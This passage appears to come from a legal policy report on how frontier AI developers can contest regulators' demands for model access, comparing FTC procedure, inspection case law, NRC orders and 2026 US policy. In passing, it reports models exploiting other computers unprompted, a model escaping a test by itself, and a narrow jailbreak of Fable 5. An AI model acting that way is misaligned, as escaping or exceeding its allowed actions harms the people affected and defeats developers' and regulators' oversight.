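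In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to check whether they were obeying the federal law on wages and hours. The publishers objected that the law did not apply to them and that the subpoenas violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court enforced the subpoenas. It held that the department did not need evidence of a violation and could investigate whether the law covered the publishers without first proving that it did. The Court could accept such a low standard partly because a judge would hear the publishers before they faced any penalty.

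Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt*, the Court lowered the standard further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, had ordered salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier ruling. The Court held that an agency may investigate merely to check that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority and reasonably clear, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The companies also complained that the order was too broad, but they had never asked the FTC to narrow it, and the Court held that against them.

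A developer in this position gets a hearing before it has to comply, but it will usually lose. Lawyers have argued in Europe that the law does not cover models in testing. That argument would be particularly weak at this stage, because under *Oklahoma Press* the agency can investigate first and settle coverage later.

### The FTC's demands to AI developers

The FTC is now using this procedure against AI companies. On 30 September 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the nonprofit evaluator METR. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas but can also require written answers and physical objects. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies,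 according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), set out how a company can object:

1. The company must meet the FTC's staff within 14 days of receiving the demand and bring people who understand the records in question. Senior staff can narrow the demand or extend the deadline.
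2. If they cannot agree, the company may file a petition to limit or quash the demand. It has 20 days from service, or until the deadline for compliance if that comes sooner. The petition may not exceed 5,000 words, and normally it can raise only issues that the company raised at the meeting.
3. A timely petition stops the clock, but only for the parts of the demand that it challenges. The rest remains due on the original date.
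4. The Commission rules within 40 days. If it rejects the petition, it sets a new deadline.
5. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand.

A company contesting an FTC demand reaches a neutral decision-maker only at the last step. According to the FTC's *A Brief Overview of the Federal Trade Commission's Investigative, Law Enforcement*, the full Commission decides petitions, so the agency reviews its own demand. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers use similar demands under a statute more favorable to the recipient. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial proceedings*, a company can petition a district court directly within 20 days, and the time for compliance is suspended while the court considers the petition.

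If Anthropic and OpenAI received their demands on the day the FTC sent them, they had to meet the staff by 28 October and file any petition by 3 November, unless the FTC gave them longer. A ruling on a petition filed on the last day would be due by 13 December. No report of a petition had appeared by early November. The companies may have been negotiating, and they had a commercial reason to avoid a petition, because the FTC publishes petitions except for any confidential parts. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic had warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. OpenAI said it would cooperate. As of 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action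 against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

FTC hearings normally take place in private before the agency's own staff, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the companies could have to testify before Congress. An executive can contest the demand to appear before obeying it. Once the hearing begins, the rule is much stricter than the one for documents. A witness's lawyer may object to a question for the record, but the witness must then answer it unless the answer would reveal legally privileged information.

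METR's involvement in the inquiry creates a problem for developers, because an evaluator's files may contain developers' secrets. The FTC's procedure is designed for objections by the recipient of a demand, so a developer would be wise to require its evaluators, by contract, to warn it promptly if an agency asks for those files.

The FTC has asked for documents and testimony. Nobody has reported it demanding a model, though it might have the power to do so. Its rules were not written with AI models in mind, but they allow it to require "electronic media or other tangible things" for testing, and a disk containing a model's weights arguably qualifies. In cases about unfair or deceptive practices, however, the rules do not let the FTC order a company to grant access to its files. The FTC could therefore have a better legal basis for demanding a copy of the weights than for demanding to work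 with them on the developer's servers. Because handing over a copy is far more dangerous, a sensible developer would offer supervised access at the first meeting.

Suppose the FTC gave the developer in the running example 14 days to supply both the unfiltered model and the weights. The developer could meet the staff in the first week and petition against the demand for the weights before the deadline. It would still have to supply the unfiltered model on day 14. The FTC would then have partial access while the dispute was decided, and the developer could withhold the weights during that time without having to prove irreparable harm. The Commission could take until about day 54 to reject the petition, and a court case would add weeks or months.

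The FTC has a somewhat harsher tool for industry studies. On 28 October 2026, it ordered nine companies to report on how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The companies had 45 days to answer and could petition against the orders. If a company fails to file such a report, the FTC can send a notice of default, and a daily penalty starts 30 days later. *Morton Salt* concerned an order of this type, so a company that delays can face penalties, but a court can still decide whether to impose them.

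### Inspections and warrants

Agencies that want to enter a building also usually need a judge's approval if the owner refuses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho was entitled to turn away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. But the Court made the warrant easy to get. An inspector does not need to suspect a particular business if a neutral plan selected it for inspection. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

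The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) applied the same idea to records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted 5–4 to strike down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker hear their objections before they faced a penalty for refusing, a safeguard called pre-compliance review.

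The right to a hearing is narrow. A hearing is necessary only if the owner objects, and an administrative law judge, who works within an agency, can conduct it. The police can demand the records with a simple form and need no evidence of a violation. In an emergency, they can act without a hearing. The city argued that any delay would let dishonest owners falsify their registers. The Court answered that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard the register until the hearing, and that the wait should be short.

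SCOTUSblog read the decision as a general rule for all administrative searches. If that reading is right, Congress could not simply copy the European system and fine a developer for missing a deadline before a neutral person had considered its objection. The developer's ability to ask a court for a suspension might count as an opportunity for review, but it would hardly count if the developer could be fined before the court ruled.

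Guarding a model would be harder than guarding a hotel register. An agency could order the developer to preserve the exact version under dispute and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would address the fear of tampering without requiring the agency to hold the weights. However, a dangerous model, unlike a guest register, could do harm while a judge considers the objection. If officials had good evidence that a model was taking part in an attack, they could probably rely on the emergency exception, but a general worry that it might be dangerous would not be enough.

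### Would frontier AI count as closely regulated?

An agency can avoid these requirements if the business belongs to a "closely regulated" industry, on the theory that anyone who enters such an industry knows inspectors will come and cannot expect much privacy from them. When it decided *Patel*, the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which it did not consider "intrinsically dangerous", even though criminals sometimes use them.

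The mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), began when a quarry company in Wisconsin turned away a federal inspector who had no warrant. The Court upheld the inspection law because mining was dangerous and the law specified how often inspectors had to come, at least four times a year for underground mines. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law meant to reduce car theft. *Burger* also set the test that the Court used in *Patel*, which has three requirements. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the statute must make inspections regular and limited enough that it can substitute for a warrant.

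Frontier AI fits the idea of a dangerous industry better than hotels do. Its most capable models can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers, and some have done so without being asked. A developer would reply that most people use the same models to write emails and software, and that the Court dismissed concerns about criminals using hotels because almost any business can serve criminals. This reply is weaker for an unreleased model that breaks out of a test by itself, since no outside criminal is involved.

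The industry's short history is a more serious obstacle, because the Court asks whether government oversight has been so extensive that nobody in the business could expect privacy. The government's best answer comes from *Dewey*, where the Court pointed out that if only old regulation counted, a new industry such as nuclear power could never face inspections without a warrant, however great the danger and however careful the law. Inspecting frontier AI developers without a warrant would therefore require a detailed statute, even though it would not require a long history of inspections. Ordinary consumer protection law is not enough, because it applies to nearly every business.

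Necessity is also difficult to show. Inspectors can find a blocked mine exit only if the operator has no time to clear it, but most model evaluations take weeks and need the developer's help. A surprise visit might reveal an undeclared model or a hidden training run, but it adds little to a test of whether a known model can help someone grow a pathogen, particularly if the developer must preserve the version being tested. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that inspectors need immediate access merely because a business could alter its records.

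A statute would also have to specify when evaluations happen and what they cover. Testing every model above a certain size before release, with a fixed list of components, might be regular enough. A power to demand any component of any model at any time would look too much like the Los Angeles rule, which let officers choose which hotels to search and how often.

A court would therefore probably not treat frontier AI as closely regulated today. A law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could change that, depending on how precisely it defined the inspections, but a developer might still be able to object. In *Dewey*, the inspectors could not force their way into the quarry. They had to ask a court for an injunction, and the company could then argue that the inspection exceeded the law or request protection for unusual privacy interests. A developer could request the same protection for its weights.

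### Orders that must be obeyed first

Congress sometimes requires businesses to correct a danger before they get a hearing. Federal mining law is the clearest example. A mine operator who contests a safety citation must normally still correct the problem within the time the inspector sets. In most other workplaces, an employer who contests a citation in good faith does not have to correct the problem until the case is over.

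*Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) concerned who could accompany mine inspectors. The law lets miners choose representatives to do so, and workers at a non-union mine in Wyoming chose two officials of the mineworkers' union who did not work there. The company feared that the union would use the visits to recruit members. It refused to post the representatives' names, although the law required it to, and asked a district court to rule in its favour before the government could issue a citation.

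The Supreme Court held that the district court had no power to hear the case because Congress had created a separate route for review. The company could contest a citation before an independent commission and then in a court of appeals. Until then, it had to comply or risk penalties of up to $5,000 a day. The Court found this fair because the penalties would become final only after both reviews, and because letting the representatives in would do the company little harm, as they would enter only during inspections and their access would be controlled. The Court left open how it would rule if compliance were much more burdensome and the penalties much more severe.

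The case helps an agency when a developer objects to a particular evaluator. If the expert has a minor connection to a competitor, the developer can probably admit the expert under supervision and contest the choice afterwards. The decision gives much less support to an order to hand over weights, because a leak could do permanent harm before the independent commission heard the dispute.

Hazardous waste cleanup orders involve far more money. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a company it considers responsible for a polluted site to clean it up. The company cannot challenge the order in court before deciding whether to obey. If it obeys, it can later recover its reasonable costs with interest by proving that it was not liable or that the work ordered was arbitrary. If it refuses, the EPA can sue to enforce the order, or clean up the site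 itself and sue for the cost.

A company that refuses an order risks large penalties if it later loses. When General Electric challenged this system, the maximum fine was $37,500 a day, and a company could also owe punitive damages of up to three times what the government had spent. If a company refused for a year and lost, and the government spent $10 million on the clean-up, the company could owe nearly $13.7 million in fines and $30 million in damages, in addition to the cost of the work.

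General Electric argued in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010) that these sums forced companies to obey without a hearing, and that an order alone could hurt a company's share price and credit. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. A company could get a hearing by refusing to comply and waiting for the EPA to sue. A judge could punish it only if it had refused wilfully and without "sufficient cause", and an objectively reasonable belief that the order was invalid counted as sufficient cause. Even then, the judge could reduce the fine or impose none. The court also held that harm from investors' reaction to an order was not a loss of property for which the Constitution required a hearing.

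This is a duty to comply first and contest later, with an exception for those who have "sufficient cause" to refuse. Such a defence could spare a developer the penalty altogether, whereas in Europe its good faith can at most reduce the fine for refusing access. Superfund law has a similar exception for access itself. The EPA can order an owner to admit inspectors and let them take samples, but a court can fine the owner only if the refusal was unreasonable.

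A law on model access could easily provide for reimbursing what a developer spent on engineers, computing power and a secure room, but reimbursement would not make disclosed information secret again. General Electric's case therefore supports making developers pay for an evaluation up front more strongly than it supports making them surrender their weights up front.

### Penalties that deter any challenge

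A penalty can be so severe that it deters people from testing whether an order is lawful. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had cut railway fares and made it a crime to charge more, with up to five years in prison for employees who disobeyed. The railways thought the fares were unconstitutionally low, but they could test the law only by asking employees to risk prison. The Supreme Court held the penalties unconstitutional, whether or not the fares were too low, because they effectively prevented the companies from challenging the fares in court.

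Under *General Electric*, large penalties are acceptable if a judge decides on them afterwards and a company with reasonable grounds for refusing can escape them. A law that fined a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing access, with no defence for a reasonable objection and no prior hearing, would be open to challenge under *Young*. That challenge would be much weaker if the developer could get a quick ruling before the fine applied.

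In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court allowed the recipients of some agency orders to challenge them in court without first disobeying them. Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled part of their building plot in Idaho with earth and rock. The EPA concluded that the land was a protected wetland and ordered them to restore it and give the agency access to the site and their records. By the EPA's calculation, they risked up to $75,000 a day in penalties, half for breaking the law and half for ignoring the order. The agency refused them a hearing, and they could not force it to sue. The Court ruled unanimously that they could challenge the order immediately because it was a final decision with legal consequences and Congress had not barred such lawsuits.

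A developer could use *Sackett* to challenge an access order if penalties began to build up as soon as it refused. The decision would be harder to use against an ordinary subpoena, because refusing one brings no penalties until a court enforces it. It also does not help where Congress has expressly postponed court review, as it did for clean-up orders.

Suing under *Sackett* does not suspend the order either. The company has to ask the judge for a stay, on conditions much like those in Luxembourg. The courts can also be slow. The EPA issued its order to the Sacketts in 2007, and the Supreme Court ruled only in 2023 that the law did not cover their land.

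### What a developer can recover after complying

Once an agency has the disputed material, it may argue that the case is moot. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992). The tax authorities had demanded tapes of conversations between church officials and their lawyers, which a court clerk in Los Angeles was holding. The church appealed against the order to hand over the tapes but could not get it suspended, and the clerk delivered them. The Court held unanimously that the appeal could continue because a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies, even though this would not fully undo the invasion of privacy.

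This remedy could work better for weights than for tapes, because an official who has heard a conversation remembers it, but nobody can memorise billions of numbers. If every copy stayed on secure machines, deleting the copies would restore most of what the developer had lost. A developer that complies under protest should therefore ask the agency to record where each copy goes, so that a later order to delete them can be carried out.

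The FTC has a faster procedure for legally privileged documents that a company discloses by mistake. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if the company took reasonable care and reacts promptly, the staff must return or destroy the documents, or sequester them until a judge rules on the claim of privilege. The rule does not cover trade secrets, and a developer that hands over model weights to meet a deadline does so deliberately. Congress could adapt the rule by requiring an evaluator to stop using disputed material as soon as the developer raises a serious objection.

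A company can sometimes get compensation when the government reveals its trade secrets, even though it cannot make them secret again. A federal pesticide law required manufacturers to give the EPA research data before selling their products. It also let the EPA use one company's data to assess a rival's product and publish some of the data. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on such research, argued that the government was taking its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

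But Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets and the company was entitled to rely on that guarantee. When it submitted data after the law changed, it knew what the EPA might do with them and accepted this in exchange for permission to sell its products. It also could not get an injunction, because it could sue for money later.

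A developer's position would therefore depend largely on what the law promised when the developer handed over the weights. If the law guaranteed secrecy and the agency then gave the weights to a competitor, the developer would have a good claim. If the law openly made access a condition of selling the model, the government would argue that the developer had accepted the bargain. The developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, so the parties would dispute which of the two a frontier model more closely resembles.

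A developer may also go uncompensated if a hacker steals its weights from a government computer. The government pays for property that it takes for public use, but a court may not regard the theft as such a taking. A law that compels developers to hand over weights could avoid this problem by making the government liable for leaks even if no official was at fault.

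## Nuclear plants in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, does not normally need a court's help to inspect one. The operator must always let the inspector in at once and can complain afterwards. By contrast, the recipient of an order to change or stop something can usually contest it before it takes effect, although the NRC can make the order binding immediately if it has special reasons.

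### Inspectors with the access of employees

Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*, requires "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" for inspectors. They must first identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation protection and personal safety. The section requires no advance notice or suspicion of a violation, and it has no procedure for objecting before the inspector enters.

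The comparison with employees also partly protects the operator, because an inspector who wants the same access as an employee has to take the same precautions. In 1979, an inspector questioned the entry procedures at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took the position that, outside certain areas, inspectors must be able to enter immediately and without an escort. In *Inspector Access to Facilities*, a legal memo for the agency, Bachmann (1980) stressed the comparison with employees when he considered plants that require a training programme "of reasonable duration". Under that comparison, an operator could hardly require inspectors to take a month-long course that none of its own workers has to take.

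Employees and contractors may not tell anyone else at the plant that an authorised inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, the operator must also provide inspectors based at the plant with an office that has full access to the facility and "visual and acoustic privacy".

The European Union's July 2026 regulation has similar aims but goes further, with access beyond employee level and a power to have the developer's logging switched off. Section 50.70 does not require a plant to stop keeping security records. The guards at the gate know who has come in, and the rule only restricts whom they may tell. A similar rule for AI would let a developer's security team keep its logs but forbid the team to tell the engineers what the evaluators were testing. This would protect evaluators less than switching off the logs, since someone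 could break the rule without their noticing, but the developer could still detect a theft.

Employee-level access exposes less at a nuclear plant than at an AI company, because an inspector who enters the control room and reads the records cannot copy the reactor, whereas someone with access to a model's weights could copy the model. The developer in the running example could therefore cite the nuclear rule to support its offer to run the unfiltered model on its own servers, since employee-level access does not include a right to take the model away. But the same rule would weaken the developer's position if it refused to let evaluators examine the weights on site while its own engineers could do so.

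### Orders that take effect before a hearing

Section 2.202 covers orders that change, suspend or revoke a licence or require some other action. The NRC can also use it against individuals who hold no licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* sets out the procedure, here in the version of July 2026:

1. The NRC states the violations or dangers, the action it is ordering and the date on which the order takes effect. It can choose immediate effect if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, and it must give its reasons.
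2. The recipient has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, unless the order sets a different period.
3. With the answer or earlier, the recipient can file a motion to set aside the immediate effect. The motion must explain, with supporting evidence, why the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
4. The NRC's staff reply in writing within five days. The presiding officer, which can be a board of three judges, may instead hear witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents for this purpose.
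5. The presiding officer decides quickly. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the presiding officer has no power to suspend it.
6. A decision to uphold the immediate effect is the agency's final word on that point. A decision to set it aside goes automatically to the NRC's commissioners, who head the agency, and does nothing until they act.

A separate hearing decides whether the order itself was justified.

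When the recipient of an immediately effective order challenges its immediate effectiveness, the recipient must produce evidence first, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff must persuade the presiding officer. The Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) put this division into the rules after a judge worried that the older wording could place the whole burden on the recipient. The staff must show adequate evidence that the recipient violated a requirement and that the violation was wilful or poses a risk that calls for immediate action.

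Evidence can be "adequate" without showing that a violation probably occurred. The NRC compares the standard to probable cause, which American police need for an arrest. But the staff must already have that evidence when they make an order immediately effective. This requirement would be awkward for an order to open an AI model to evaluators, who often test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Section 50.70 lets nuclear inspectors look without any evidence of a violation, so the staff need evidence only when they want to order something based on what they found.

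In one respect, this standard is more favorable to the recipient than the one EU judges apply. A developer seeking interim relief in Luxembourg must prove irreparable harm, while the recipient of an NRC order can win because the staff's evidence is too weak. However, the EU judge can freeze a demand provisionally, and an NRC board cannot freeze an order. The NRC relies on quick decisions instead. When it introduced the motion in 1992, it expected a ruling within about 15 days.

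### Two challenges to immediate effect

The next two cases show what happens to someone who has to obey an order before a hearing, though neither was about access to a plant.

On 24 August 2020, the NRC barred Joseph Shea, a senior executive at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), from all NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. The staff alleged that he had helped to dismiss an employee for raising concerns about the working environment, knowing that this was illegal. By the time the board ruled, Shea was in a job unrelated to TVA's nuclear licences.

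In his motion, filed on 22 September, he argued that TVA's lawyers had found misconduct by the employee, and that a review board of executives and others had concluded that dismissing her would not break the rule against retaliation. The staff called the lawyers' investigation "window dressing". The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) set aside the immediate effect on 3 November by two votes to one, because the staff had produced no evidence that the reviews were a sham. The dissenting judge thought his colleagues had weighed the evidence too early and the staff had met the low standard.

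Shea remained barred after winning before the board. The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) confirmed the board's decision only on 15 January 2021, in an order expressly limited to the question of immediate effect. A week later, the staff withdrew the whole ban, which had been in force for almost five months. The board alone had taken 42 days to decide a motion that the NRC expects a board to decide in about 15. In the related case against TVA, the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021) withdrew a penalty of $606,942 in November 2021, after the board had ruled for TVA on most of the alleged violations.

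The second case is older than the 1992 procedure. In 1986, the NRC suspended the licence of Advanced Medical Systems, an Ohio company, with immediate effect. The company denied the alleged violations and asked the staff to lift the suspension until the hearing. When the staff refused, the company asked the licensing board to suspend the order. While that motion was pending, it offered to take corrective steps. On 2 February 1987, the staff let the company resume work subject to conditions, according to the NRC's later account.

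The board upheld the suspension order in 1990. In 1994, the commissioners rejected the company's appeal by four votes to none, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the vote. But the company had negotiated its way back to work more than seven years before that final ruling. An AI developer might likewise get relief sooner by offering the regulator a workable alternative than by challenging the whole demand.

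### Whether the motion offers real protection

Critics have good grounds for expecting such motions to fail. The staff need little evidence, the recipient cannot demand the staff's evidence, and even a successful motion has no effect until the commissioners confirm it. It is harder to establish how often motions fail, because the 2015 rule does not include the number granted or refused. A recipient can win, as Shea did, but his was a split decision on a charge that required proof of what he knew. The staff could more easily support a charge that does not depend on someone's state of mind.

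Some people do not file the motion. In January 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, for five years with immediate effect. He demanded a hearing but did not challenge the immediate effect. The board decided his case in August 2009, more than three and a half years into the ban. Federal prosecutors had meanwhile brought a criminal case against him over the same events.

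Before the NRC adopted the 2015 rule, two industry groups, the Nuclear Energy Institute and STARS Alliance, asked the agency to issue fewer immediately effective orders, explain them in more detail and give recipients the investigators' report and all the evidence. They also wanted a clearer definition of adequate evidence and did not think wilfulness alone should justify immediate effect. Shea's case later lent some support to the request for evidence. He said he learned only from the staff's reply to his motion that a review board participant had doubts about the dismissal.

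The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the staff already had to justify making an order effective immediately and that boards had enough power to keep the proceedings fair. It considered most of the proposals too far-reaching for a rule meant only to clarify the procedure, and invited the groups to petition for a separate rule. It had given a more substantial answer in 1992, when it acknowledged that an immediate order could lead to someone losing their job but held that health and safety mattered more.

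That answer is convincing when a delay might expose people to radiation. It is much less convincing for the rule that keeps an order in force after the recipient has won a motion against it. The industry groups also proposed that a successful motion take effect at once unless the staff persuaded the commissioners to suspend it. In Shea's case, the ban continued for another 73 days after a board found that the staff lacked even adequate evidence.

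### What frontier AI lacks

Nuclear operators have reason to accept these rules because they know them before they enter the industry. A company needs an NRC licence to run a power reactor, and it can stay out of the business if it finds the inspections intolerable. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a comparable licence to train a frontier model. Choosing to place a model on the EU market is a form of acceptance, but many developers had built their businesses before the European Commission could demand access. This form of acceptance also does not cover a model that a company never puts on the market.

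Resident inspectors make the duty less burdensome because they work at the plant full-time, where they can learn how it normally runs and settle many small disagreements over access in person. An evaluator who arrives under a two-week order lacks this familiarity with the developer. In 2026, some AI companies promised to embed evaluators in their laboratories. Those evaluators might gain this familiarity, but they would be there with the companies' consent.

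The government investigates the backgrounds of Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees and grants them security clearances. There is no recognised clearance for people who evaluate frontier models, so a developer has more reason than a nuclear operator to ask who its evaluators will be.

When a dispute reaches a hearing, a nuclear operator can expect judges who understand the technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission draws its three-member boards from a panel that includes lawyers, nuclear physicists, engineers, chemists and economists. The boards belong to the agency, and its commissioners can review their decisions, so the boards are less independent than a court. Shea's board still ruled against the agency's staff, and the commissioners agreed. Frontier AI has no such tribunal. If the developer in the running example argued that activations would serve the test as well as weights,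 the General Court would have to learn the subject from the parties and any experts it appointed.

Even a specialised tribunal would not protect the weights if it had to follow the NRC's procedure. Suppose an order took effect immediately and gave the developer 14 days to hand over a copy. For a motion filed on day 3, the board would rule on day 18 if it took the expected 15 days, or on day 45 if it took as long as Shea's board. But the developer would have to hand over the weights by day 14, because the NRC's boards cannot suspend the order. A law that borrowed this procedure for AI would have to let the tribunal suspend the handover.

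## American frontier AI policy in 2026

No federal statute lets an American agency inspect a frontier model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect a reactor. In 2026, the government got access to models by asking for it, and used export-control law when it wanted to restrict two of them. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would make access compulsory. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give a developer a hearing and an appeal if the government shuts down its model, but not if the developer thinks an evaluator is asking for too much.

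### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up voluntary testing. Agencies had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. This access comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", organisations that also get early access, so the government's testing may end well before the public release.

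The order mainly concerns models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the agencies use a classified process to measure models' abilities. The access clause, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, makes access subject to appropriate protection for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on it. Smaller developers may therefore not know what the government will ask for.

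A developer that objects can refuse. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The developer in the running example could offer the unfiltered model on its own servers and withhold the weights, and the NSA would have to accept the offer or forgo access. But if the developer thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model, it would have no obvious place to appeal. A court would probably decline to review the designation, because designation alone does not impose a legal duty.

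The right to refuse may also be weaker in practice than on paper. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies have probably concluded that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. She cites the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when they end. She wants developers to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to another government authority, and she wants release to be the default once the time runs out.

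That default would protect developers from endless reviews, but it would also reward a developer for giving access slowly. The period should therefore start only when the evaluator has the access it needs, and a third party would have to decide when that is. De Mooy also calls notice and appeal minimum rights in every other regulated field, including export controls. That overstates the protections in export-control law, as Anthropic found in June.

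### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI matched the promise for its own operations. No statute requires either company to keep its promise, and no public procedure appears to exist for disputes over what the evaluators may see.

If an embedded evaluator asked to examine a model's weights and the company refused, the evaluator could accept a narrower test, announce that the company had limited the evaluation, or leave. A confidentiality agreement might forbid the announcement. The company could end the arrangement if it thought the evaluator was asking for too much. A good contract would name an arbitrator who could settle disputes within days, and would guarantee the evaluator's right to report what the company had withheld.

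A developer that advertised full access for evaluators while withholding part of it could be deceiving its customers, which would give the FTC grounds to act. However, the FTC would struggle to enforce a vague promise, and a case about misleading advertising might not get evaluators the access they were denied.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality.

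The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix the flaws in it. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it could not respond to any stronger evidence the government had without seeing it.

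Anthropic complied the same day but said publicly that it disagreed. There is no report that it went to court. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what De Mooy counts as a 19-day shutdown.

A lawsuit would have been difficult. Such orders are usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute on court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but those claims are much harder to win than a claim that the agency had weak evidence. The ordinary export rules allow some appeals within the Commerce Department, but filing one does not suspend the decision. Disobeying an export order can be a crime, so few companies would disobey one to test whether it is lawful.

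The order restricted two models but did not demand access to them, so Anthropic did not have to disclose any secrets. Lifting the order restored most of what the company had lost. The episode is still a warning about voluntary testing. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet it did not get a hearing before the shutdown. The company called for a power to block unsafe models under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

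### An evaluator's access under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

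The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. The assessment would also cover models that only the company uses, so a developer could not raise the objection that lawyers have raised in Europe about models still in testing.

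Section 5(e) requires the developer to give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and all other information "reasonably necessary" for the IVO's work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, describes this as access "at any time", but those words do not appear in section 5(e). Under the section's wording, a developer that needs a week to prepare a secure room could argue that access a week later was still timely.

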